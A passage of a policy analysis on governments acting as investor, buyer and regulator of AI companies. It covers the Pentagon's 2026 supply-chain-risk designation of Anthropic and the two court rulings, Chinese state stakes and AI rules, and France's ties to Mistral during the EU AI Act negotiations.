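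Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to make the designation and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

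Agencies with no part in the dispute complied at once. The Treasury, the State Department and the agency that oversees housing finance cut their ties with Anthropic. The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress set up as an independent safety regulator, refused a request to use Claude. Its formal independence did not keep it out of the Pentagon's dispute with a supplier.

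The legal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed two letters dated 3 March, which reached Anthropic on 4 March. One invoked 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the other 41 U.S.C. 4713, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026). On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

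### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote section 3252 in 2010, when it feared that a global electronics industry would let enemies plant faulty or malicious components in military systems. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Officials more typically apply the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, according to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026). The government had never publicly used either power against an American company before this dispute, and *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) calls the section 3252 designation unprecedented.

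Each statute sends challenges to a different court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March:

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, Northern District of California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency ruling | 26 March: judge blocks the label | 8 April: judges leave the label in force |
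| Main ruling | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label lawful, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic seeking a rehearing |

Lin's March injunction covered Trump's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 letter, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Government lawyers had already narrowed the label's meaning at the hearing. According to Wiley Rein, they said defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system.

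By summer the government had abandoned more of its case. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it lacked the access to do so, and the government offered nothing to contradict it. The government also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors from all dealings with the company. It could still argue that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version of Claude. Any AI supplier could do that, so officials relied on the claim that they could not trust Anthropic in particular.

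In her 59-page ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing and exceeded its powers under section 3252. She relied heavily on the timing. The two limits had been in force for two years while the Pentagon vetted, cleared and praised the company, and no official had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. In his memorandum, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown.

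A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was consistent with the court ruling because the section 4713 letter was still in force and Lin had no authority to review it. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) contrasts the statement with remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick and describes an administration "not entirely aligned" on the company.

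The D.C. Circuit had shown more deference from the start. When it refused to suspend the label in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court did not rule on whether the label was lawful until 25 September, when a divided panel upheld it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

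Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product in a way that denies its function to the government. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as saying the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so good intentions were no defence. The Pentagon had given no advance notice, but the majority considered any error harmless because Anthropic had since made its case and Hegseth had rejected it in June. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

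Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because the circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

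### Whether a vendor may limit lawful use

The government's best argument is that decisions about military force should rest with a president, whom voters can remove, rather than with a software company's chief executive, whom they cannot. If each supplier set its own limits on military use, a commander would need to know which missions each product could be used for, and might learn of a dispute at a critical moment. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. He was also alarmed when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. According to press reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no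 objection to that use.

The worry is harder to dismiss for an AI model than for a truck or a radio, because the maker shapes the model's behaviour in training and nobody can read the finished model to see what it will do in every situation. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, but the D.C. Circuit majority said that the military cannot stay on old versions forever, so it depends on Anthropic's choices every time it upgrades.

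All of this is a good reason to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it change suppliers. It is harder to judge whether the Pentagon also needed a security label. Other contractors build Claude into products they sell to the military, so cancelling one agreement would not have removed it. The majority accepted that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to examining every contractor's use of the model. Lin pointed out that Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem of subcontractors, and that ordinary procurement rules already provide ways to deal with them. The problem is real and could justify an order covering military systems, but not removing Claude from a housing agency or forbidding an aircraft manufacturer to use it for payroll.

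Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly, in a contract the Pentagon had accepted, and that officials punished it with a power meant for saboteurs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, agreed. She thought that words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law showed that Congress meant to cover deceptive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms. Hegseth's own conduct supports her reading. He threatened to compel Anthropic to supply more, which he would be unlikely to do if he believed that the company might sabotage its software.

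### When the buyer holds the security power

The two courts disagree about why officials acted against Anthropic. Lin concluded that they were punishing the company for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon acted because of the company's "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential". The majority's finding clears the government of retaliation, but it is consistent with the Cato Institute's account of a buyer that used a security power to win contract terms. The government treated the firm more harshly, the opposite of forbearance, in order to weaken the firm's own safeguards.

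To keep the risk assessment separate from the purchase negotiations, Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before the secretary can use section 3252. Michael instead wrote the assessment while negotiating the contract. He explained that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for AI supply-chain risks, but nobody had amended the regulation. Lin treated the substitution as a violation. The D.C. Circuit majority, applying the other statute, drew the Pentagon's reasons largely from Michael's assessment and upheld the result. Separating duties within a department is therefore weak protection if the department can reassign the work and defend the outcome under a different law.

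American courts give the government more room to respond to a contractor's speech when it acts as a customer than when it governs the public. Lin refused the government that extra room because a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies went far beyond ending a purchase. She also observed that making a public example of one company deters others, in this case probably the rest of the AI industry.

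Safety regulation usually protects the public from a manufacturer, as when an inspector checks a drug or an aircraft, but Anthropic's limits protected people from something the state might do with the product. No agency involved had much reason to defend them, because the institution they restrained was also judging them. Congress could settle the matter by writing its own rules on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it chose and leave companies less to negotiate.

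Despite the label, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around mid-April, according to news reports that Lin cites. An attractive product gives a supplier some protection, but much less than Boeing has, because the Pentagon cannot quickly replace Boeing's military aircraft. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic because he believed he had other vendors.

### What rival laboratories accepted

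OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company said its contract permitted all lawful purposes and tied the restrictions on autonomous weapons and surveillance to existing law and Pentagon policy. This leaves the government to decide which uses are allowed, because a later change in the law or the policy can change what the contract permits. OpenAI also said it would keep its own technical safeguards on the models. In a leaked internal memorandum, Amodei called this "safety layer" "safety theater", though he was writing about his closest competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. Hegseth's January order requires the same lawful-use clause from any other laboratory that sells AI services to the Pentagon.

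The designation made it more damaging to refuse that clause. Without the injunction, Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Henderson warned that whichever firm replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, treats the ruling as a new source of uncertainty for every contractor.

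It is harder to show that the threat has changed how any laboratory behaves. The government pointed out that Anthropic kept speaking freely and its revenue grew in the spring, and the D.C. Circuit found in April that the company had not shown any loss of speech during the case. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting Anthropic for most of that time. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors never raised these concerns. If that was accurate, the rivals had no similar limits to give up, and the pressure would matter most to a company whose later tests find its model unfit for some military task.

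A group of employees from two of those rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. The docket lists no brief from either company.

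## China: state investment, state contracts and AI regulation

The Chinese government has been investor, customer and regulator of the same AI companies for much longer than the US government has. Its 2017 national plan aimed to put China at the forefront of AI by 2030 and relied mainly on private firms. Legal scholars disagree about the result. Cheng and Lim see a cooperative arrangement in which the state seldom controls companies outright. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor who studies Chinese regulation, thinks the state is too deeply involved in the industry to regulate it strictly.

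Cheng and Lim studied 15 "AI National Champions", companies that the Ministry of Science and Technology chose between 2017 and 2019 to lead fields such as speech recognition and autonomous driving. They read corporate constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and policy documents, and interviewed a few industry insiders. They looked more closely at several firms, including Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek and Yitu. They aimed to describe how the state deals with companies, not to measure the effects, and they acknowledge that public documents miss some channels of influence.

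### Minority stakes and board seats

The state owned an average of 6.17% of the 15 companies in December 2024. Ten of them had no state shareholding. Without Hikvision, a surveillance camera maker in which the state held 41.6%, the average falls to 3.6%. Cheng and Lim write that the state owns equity in only three of the companies, but their table lists five. One of the two they leave out is Yitu, which is probably the clearest role conflict on the list because it sells facial recognition to the police and has 23.72% state ownership.

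Board seats give the state more influence than its shares alone would. China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator, agreed to buy 15% of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, a stake that had fallen to about 12% by 2021. It gained one seat on the board of directors, one on the supervisory board and one on a new committee that advises on major investments and research priorities. In return, it promised not to increase its stake without the consent of iFlytek's controlling shareholders. The two companies also signed a cooperation agreement on voice technology and customer support.

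The chairman of a holding company owned by the city of Shenzhen sits on a similar committee at the insurance group Ping An, although the holding company owns only 5.29% of the group. Ping An reported that it had adopted all the committee members' suggestions in 2024. The committee may have real influence, or it may suggest only what managers already want. Cheng and Lim describe no case in which a state director raised a safety problem, so it is unclear whether these seats improve oversight as better information could.

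### Golden shares

A "golden share" is a small stake, often about 1%, that carries special rights. The Communist Party proposed "special management shares" in 2013 for state media companies that it was restructuring, and state bodies later acquired such shares in private technology firms. According to Cheng and Lim, golden shares typically carry a veto over decisions such as investment direction and executive appointments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls an important holder, the China Internet Investment Fund, which has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba.

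ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Chinese chatbot Doubao, is the best-known example. In 2021 a company owned by the CAC's fund and two other state bodies took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors, an official who had worked at the CAC. A 1% stake would not normally come with a board seat. If a golden share also carries a veto, its holder can block a chief executive whom every other shareholder supports.

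ByteDance has called this a common arrangement for news and information platforms in China, which suggests that its main purpose is control over content. Cheng and Lim's average understates the state's presence because they recorded ownership of each group's parent company where it was listed. Tencent therefore appears in their table with no state equity, even though the CAC's fund owns part of a subsidiary.

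### State money in the leading model developers

Cheng and Lim's list predates the companies that now lead Chinese AI, and state funds have recently bought into several of them. Deals involving foreign investors had fallen from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. American limits on investing in Chinese AI sped up the decline, and private Chinese investors could not fill the gap.

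Three national funds now invest heavily in AI. Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a trade comparison of the three, gives these figures for October 2026:

| Fund | Sponsors | Size in yuan | AI investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | CAC, finance ministry | 100 billion planned, 30.1 billion paid in | At least 36 of 100 |
| China Mobile's industry fund | China Mobile | 26 billion | About 43 of 58 |
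| National AI fund | Industry ministry, finance ministry | 60.06 billion | About 16, all in AI |

The national AI fund, set up in January 2025, bought about 0.28% of DeepSeek in the company's first outside funding round, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). A stock-exchange filing by another investor valued DeepSeek at 350.88 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars). The fund's stake was therefore worth about 980 million yuan, which matches the figure in Sina's comparison. In October 2026 DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more from investors that included state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*.

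State investors have also bought into Kling AI, the video-generation business of the short-video company Kuaishou. They took part in Kling AI's $3 billion funding round (Jiang, 2026, *Kuaishou files for US$3 billion Kling AI funding round in Hong Kong*). The national AI fund then agreed to invest 1.4 billion yuan (TechNode, 2026, *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment*), for which it received about 1.14%, according to Sina. In the spring, state-backed funds from Beijing and Shanghai became shareholders in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot (Cheng, 2026, *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*). The national fund later led a Moonshot round worth more than $3.5 billion, but the size of its own contribution is not public.

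These stakes are too small to create much financial pressure. If a regulator's decision lowered DeepSeek's value by 2%, the national AI fund would lose about 20 million yuan, or roughly $3 million. A 2% fall in OpenAI's value would have cost the US government $0.85 billion on the proposed stake.

Two of the bodies that regulate AI in China also sponsor funds that invest in AI firms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) receives the security assessments that developers must complete before launching many AI services, and its fund has invested in six developers of large models, including Unisound and ModelBest. The industry ministry helped to issue China's 2023 rules on generative AI, and it sponsors the fund that owns part of DeepSeek. Both regulators therefore have a duty to judge products whose success would reflect well on their investments.

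By October 2026, 36 companies in the CAC's portfolio had gone public. If the CAC halted a company's product shortly before its listing, it could harm its own fund's sale of shares. Going public also helps AI start-ups win government customers, according to RSIS's *China's AI Start-ups as National Champions*. China Mobile is both investor and customer. In April 2025 it organised 21 companies, all from its fund's portfolio, into an alliance to supply it with AI capabilities.

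The national AI fund's secrecy makes favouritism hard to check. On 19 October an industry ministry official said the fund had backed good projects but did not name them or give amounts. Sina's comparison relies on company registrations and press reports, which cover about 5.4 billion yuan, less than a tenth of the fund. Registrations show who owns shares but rarely show vetoes or other special rights.

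### Subsidies and selective enforcement

The central government sets goals for AI, and provinces and cities decide how to reach them. Cheng and Lim found that local officials steer companies more by subsidy than by penalty. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. Officials' promotions depend partly on local growth and technological progress, so driving away a leading AI company can damage their careers.

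Some cities also relax the rules. In 2022 Wuhan let Baidu run commercial driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on liability for autonomous vehicles. Baidu had more than 400 of them by 2024, when one hit a pedestrian and prompted new questions about safety and insurance. In Shenzhen the delivery company Meituan began commercial drone trials in 2021, two years before the national aviation regulator gave it formal approval.

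According to Cheng and Lim's figures, the state owned no shares in Baidu's parent company, so Wuhan's leniency probably had little to do with ownership. The city's wish to attract the industry was enough to explain it. Cheng and Lim regard such flexibility as cooperation, because companies get room to experiment and local governments get investment, but for the pedestrian it meant weaker oversight. Their examples show that cities sometimes suspend oversight to attract firms, but they chose these cases as illustrations and do not report how often cities enforce the rules.

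Companies also take part in making the rules. In 2022, Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, used his seat on a national political advisory body to propose policies to speed up the commercial use of autonomous vehicles. Cheng and Lim cite research by Hanming Fang and colleagues, who found that Chinese firms spend more on entertainment and donations when local leaders change. This is good evidence that companies try to win favor with new officials, but not that the officials reward them with lighter enforcement.

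### Police contracts and facial recognition

Facial recognition shows how the state's purchases can strengthen the industry it regulates. Companies need vast numbers of face images to train their software, and the Chinese police have them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether police contracts helped companies develop products for other customers.

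The study linked almost every Chinese facial-recognition company to its government contracts and to official records of new software. A neural network sorted the software into commercial and government products. The study classed a police contract as "data-rich" if the local area had more than the median number of high-resolution cameras, and "data-scarce" otherwise. It then compared how companies' output changed after each kind of contract. Every company in this comparison had worked for the police, so having a police contract could not by itself explain the difference between the groups.

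Companies with data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years than those with data-scarce contracts. The two groups' output had not differed in this way before the contracts. Beraja and colleagues ruled out other explanations, including easier access to capital, better reputation, different tasks and connections with local governments. They could not fully control for changes that might have made a company both more productive and more likely to win a data-rich contract.

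Their model explains why working for the police could help or hurt a company's commercial business. The company's commercial output is q_c = F_c(d_g, d_p, s, n_c) and its government output is q_g = F_g(d_g, d_p, s, n_g). Both depend on government data d_g, private data d_p and other shared resources s, such as tools for managing large datasets. Staff and equipment, n_c and n_g, can serve only one side at a time. A police contract therefore takes engineers away from commercial work but provides data, or algorithms trained on them, that both sides can use. In the Chinese case, the benefit from data was larger than the loss of engineers.

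Cheng and Lim doubt that companies can reuse police data so freely. They found that a contract between Yitu and a railway police bureau required the company to hand over the source code and other materials it had developed for the system, keep no copies, and return and delete all data. A Huawei contract for cloud services in Sichuan province set a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for breaching similar terms. Cheng and Lim suggest that companies innovate after such contracts because the government pays them to build customised products.

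Payment and customisation cannot easily explain the results, though, because data-rich and data-poor police contracts both involve them. They could explain the results only if the data-rich contracts required more inventive work, a possibility that Beraja and colleagues tested. The contracts that Cheng and Lim studied are strong evidence of what companies promised but weak evidence of what they did, and Cheng and Lim acknowledge that undisclosed data-sharing is possible. A company can also comply with its contract and still keep the experience its engineers gained from handling millions of faces.

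*AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) finds that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest, that the purchases reduced later unrest, and that the suppliers then innovated more. This gives the state two reasons to avoid strict privacy rules, which could weaken its control over protests and slow an industry it promotes. The police buy the technology, supply data and, through the Ministry of Public Security, help write the rules on AI.

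### Zhang's case that industrial aims make regulation lenient

*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) makes the most influential argument that these roles soften regulation. Zhang accepts that China regulated AI early and that its rules look demanding, but argues that the 2023 measures on generative AI and several local AI laws protect the public very little. In her view, the government uses them mainly to show companies, investors and officials that it supports the industry, and to coordinate their efforts.

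Zhang gives several reasons for this leniency. The state makes AI policy, invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is not strongly committed to strict rules. American restrictions on advanced chips made it more anxious to keep up, and a weak economy in 2023 made it reluctant to burden business. Harms such as discrimination, job losses and breaches of privacy had not yet threatened political stability. She thinks the approach may give Chinese firms a short-term advantage, but that regulation could lag so far behind the technology that accidents or even disasters follow. Zhang (2023) had already warned that protecting large technology firms from accountability could entrench them and eventually stifle innovation.

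It is hard to tell how much of this leniency comes from the state's several roles, because the chip restrictions and the economic slump encouraged leniency at the same time. Zhang's own account also describes how the government punished its largest technology companies with unusual speed between 2020 and 2022, even though it was already investing in the industry and buying from it. The state's roles may explain why officials are lenient by default, but political priorities seem to decide when they become stricter.

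### Content control and safety oversight

Chinese regulation is strict about political content. In 2018 the authorities temporarily removed Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, from app stores for circulating inappropriate content. In early 2023 they told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and Apple later removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Zhang thinks the government regulates AI so actively mainly because it fears losing control over public debate. Here the state's roles as investor and regulator work together, since a director appointed through a golden share can enforce the same limits from inside the company.

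Safety oversight is meant instead to determine whether a model could cause accidents, help attackers or harm its users, whatever its politics. China requires approval before launch, which the United States does not, but only for services that can shape public opinion. The 2023 measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses internally without offering them to the public. A company therefore needs an assessment for a student chatbot but not for a far more capable model used only in its own laboratory. Some of the checks may still improve safety, because the assessment requires detailed information about the model and its training data.

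Rules from 2025 and 2026 have weakened Zhang's claim that Chinese AI law does little to protect the public. Since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content, which helps people recognise fakes. On 10 April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued measures on AI companions that imitate human personalities and offer sustained emotional interaction. According to a University of Cologne blog, these are the first national rules in the world specifically for such services, and Chinese regulators now treat emotional dependence as a risk in its own right. Protecting lonely users has little to do with censorship, and companies may lose some of their most devoted customers as a result. But the measures are narrow, and exclude customer service and informational question-and-answer tools.

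National policy still combines safety with growth. In January 2026 President Xi Jinping told officials that AI was as transformative as the steam engine but must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). A single article in an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which took effect the same month, commits the state to support AI research, build computing infrastructure and strengthen safety supervision. Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey of developments up to May 2026, describes a Five-Year Plan organised around domestic capacity and the spread of AI through the economy.

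Enforcement has been extensive, but mostly against misuse and unlawful content. In June 2025 the CAC said the first stage of a campaign against AI abuses had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of content. Its targets included face-swapping, voice imitation, missing labels and services that had not completed registration. The campaign is hard to call lenient, but it does not show how the CAC would treat a leading developer whose new model was dangerous yet politically harmless. A conflict with industrial policy would matter most in that case.

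The campaign's totals also do not separate companies with state shareholders from the rest. The CAC publishes a list of registered generative AI services, with the date each completed registration, which outsiders could use to compare developers in the CAC's own portfolio with their rivals. But the list omits application dates, so it does not show how long each company waited, and it leaves out companies that the CAC turned down.

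## France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

China's internet regulator invests in companies whose products it assesses. France also owns part of an AI developer, Mistral, and buys from it, but the main law on Mistral's models is the EU's AI Act. The EU passed the act in 2024 after negotiations between the European Parliament, the 27 member states and the European Commission, the EU's executive. French ministers helped shape the rules on general-purpose models but do not enforce them.

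Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. The company builds language models, many of which customers can download and run on their own machines. At a parliamentary hearing in May 2026, the chair, Isabelle Rauch, told Mensch that all his main competitors were from outside Europe and that many hopes rested on his company.

### Bpifrance, the ministries and a former minister

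Bpifrance is a public investment bank owned by the French state and the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial group. It lends to French companies and buys shares in them. It joined Mistral's first funding round, a €100 million round in June 2023, and the next one that December, but kept confidential how much it invested in each, according to Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI*. Bpifrance also promotes the AI industry. Bpifrance (2025) reported that it had channelled more than €3.4 billion into AI projects, largely under the national investment programme France 2030.

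Bpifrance must have held less than 11% of Mistral after the September 2025 funding round. In that round the Dutch company ASML, which makes machines for printing chips, invested €1.3 billion and became Mistral's main shareholder with 11%, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). The round raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, and Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists Bpifrance among seven other investors. Together, the other investors can have bought only about 3.4% of the company with the remaining €400 million.

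Mensch testified under oath, speaking from memory, that French public bodies accounted for about 10% of Mistral's software revenue and public bodies everywhere for about 20%. His testimony is in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), the transcript of that hearing in the lower house of parliament. Mistral was aiming for €1 billion of revenue by the end of 2026, so French public orders might be under €100 million. The buyers include the armed forces ministry, the employment agency France Travail and Dinum, which runs the civil service's shared digital services.

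Eight days before the hearing, 19 entities of the Caisse des Dépôts group had jointly agreed to buy AI services and computing power from Mistral. The contract starts with nearly 40,000 licences and could reach 100,000 users, according to Caisse des Dépôts (2026). Bpifrance is one of the 19, which makes it both a shareholder and a customer. The group's chief executive, Olivier Sichel, described supporting French technology companies as an essential mission that public orders in particular should serve. The Daily Upside's *The Dutch Connection* reports that President Emmanuel Macron has also urged large firms to do business with Mistral.

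Mistral's relations with the military are much easier than Anthropic's were with the Pentagon. Mensch told the deputies that Mistral claims no say over how the armed forces finally use its products, because the army has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Mistral only explains how reliable its tools are. This avoids disputes over use, but it also means that the supplier's contract adds no limits to those in French law. France does regulate the company in one way, by licensing exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Mensch said these controls apply to Mistral's defence work, which includes sales to French allies.

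Cédric O, the junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, was another link between Mistral and the government. He was an adviser and major shareholder when the company launched, according to Fortune (2025). His biography at the Prairie Institute, a French AI research centre, describes him as a non-executive co-founder and a member of the national committee of experts on AI. The High Authority for Transparency, which polices conflicts of interest in French public life, had barred him from lobbying or owning shares in the technology sector for three years, according to Digital Watch's *French government under scrutiny for alleged controversial Influence*. Some members of parliament demanded an account of his investments after press reports that he had bought Mistral shares. The digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, denied the allegations and said preventing such conflicts was the High Authority's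 job.

### The joint paper of November 2023

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Its draft regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, according to how much harm they could do. In June 2023 the Parliament added duties for the makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The member states then had to agree a final text with the Parliament, and in November France, Germany and Italy sent the other member states a joint paper opposing those duties.

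France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Companies would choose whether to sign a code, but it would bind them once they had, as The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains. There would be no sanctions at first. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model, according to The Paypers' *France, Germany and Italy agree on AI regulation*.

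The three governments argued that the danger comes from how people use AI, not from the technology itself. On this view, a law should regulate the company that uses a model to reject loan applications, not the model's developer. They also objected to writing "untested norms" into law, according to Table.Media's *Berlin, Paris and Rome only want self-commitment for foundation models* (2023). This objection was reasonable because in 2023 there was no agreed method for measuring how dangerous a model was.

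The argument's weakness is that a small firm building on someone else's model cannot inspect how the model was trained or repair its faults. If a model readily helps people write malicious software, every product built on it may do the same, and only the model's developer can change that. A group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter later that month that leaving foundation models out of the Act could make it a historic failure.

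### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. France, Germany and Italy lost on the main point, because the Act imposes binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. They did get a code of practice, lighter rules for open models and a high threshold for the strictest duties.

| Issue | Joint paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Codes of conduct | Binding law, with a voluntary code of practice as one way to comply |
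| Documentation | Model cards | Technical documents, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; some exemptions for open models |
| Safety testing | No duty in law | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports for models with "systemic risk" |
| Penalties | None at first | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or steps of arithmetic, to train it. A developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. At the time of the deal, outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about twice the threshold, while Mistral's two published models were far below it. The threshold therefore spared Mistral the most demanding duties, at least at first.

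If the threshold was a favour to Mistral, it lasted less than a year. Outside estimates placed Mistral Large 2, released in July 2024, above it. By 2026 the company could cross it in about two weeks. Mensch said that Mistral often builds 40-megawatt computing clusters and that each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, which makes roughly 20,000 chips per cluster. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fair assumption for Nvidia's H100, a cluster would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 350 hours.

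### Whether the stake explains the French position

France defended its position on grounds of competitiveness and independence. A few days after the December deal, Macron complained that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented, and that Britain, France's closest European rival in AI, would have no such rules. Ministers also wanted Europe to have its own models so that it would not depend on American suppliers.

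The argument from independence looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. The two companies had been negotiating while Mistral lobbied to soften the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. But the argument has looked stronger since June 2026, when the US government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. In a report carried by Euronext, a Mistral executive later said that politics affects access to AI products and that Europe needs its own provider. The executive did not refer directly to Anthropic.

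Mensch's complaint about the cost of regulation is harder to accept. He told the deputies that overlapping rules on data, copyright and AI deter new founders and favour big American companies, which can afford lawyers and lobbyists. Yet Mistral had five compliance staff among 1,000 employees, which he called manageable. The Act's most expensive duties also fall on developers that can pay for very large training runs, which few new founders can do.

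The French state had very little money at stake in Mistral in 2023. Investors valued the company at about €2 billion that December. If Bpifrance had owned 5%, and strict rules had cut the company's value by 2%, the public loss would have been €2 million, too little for any finance ministry to hold up a European law.

Germany and Italy also signed the paper. Germany had its own start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, but private companies such as Bosch and the Schwarz retail group led its funding round that November. Italy had no developer of similar standing. Neither government had a shareholding comparable to France's, yet both took the same view, which suggests that wanting to promote European industry was enough to lead a government to it. The three governments even wanted the codes to bind small providers as well as large ones. When the Parliament considered starting with the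 big, mostly American companies, the three governments replied that customers might trust exempt European firms less. A government concerned only with the value of its Mistral shares would probably have accepted the exemption.

Some of the French position may still need another explanation. France was the last of the three countries to drop its objections, in early February 2024. Senator Catherine Morin-Desailly told the government that Cédric O and Mistral had influenced its stance in order to weaken the law, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. O's seat on the expert committee gave him access, and Mistral lobbied. But France also had the most promising AI company of the three, which would make its government stubborn whoever owned the shares. Comparing French policy before and after the investment does not help much. Bpifrance invested less than two months after Mistral was founded,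 so there was hardly a time when France had the company to defend but no stake in it.

### Enforcement in Brussels

The Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. The office can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the power to enforce them with fines followed in August 2026.

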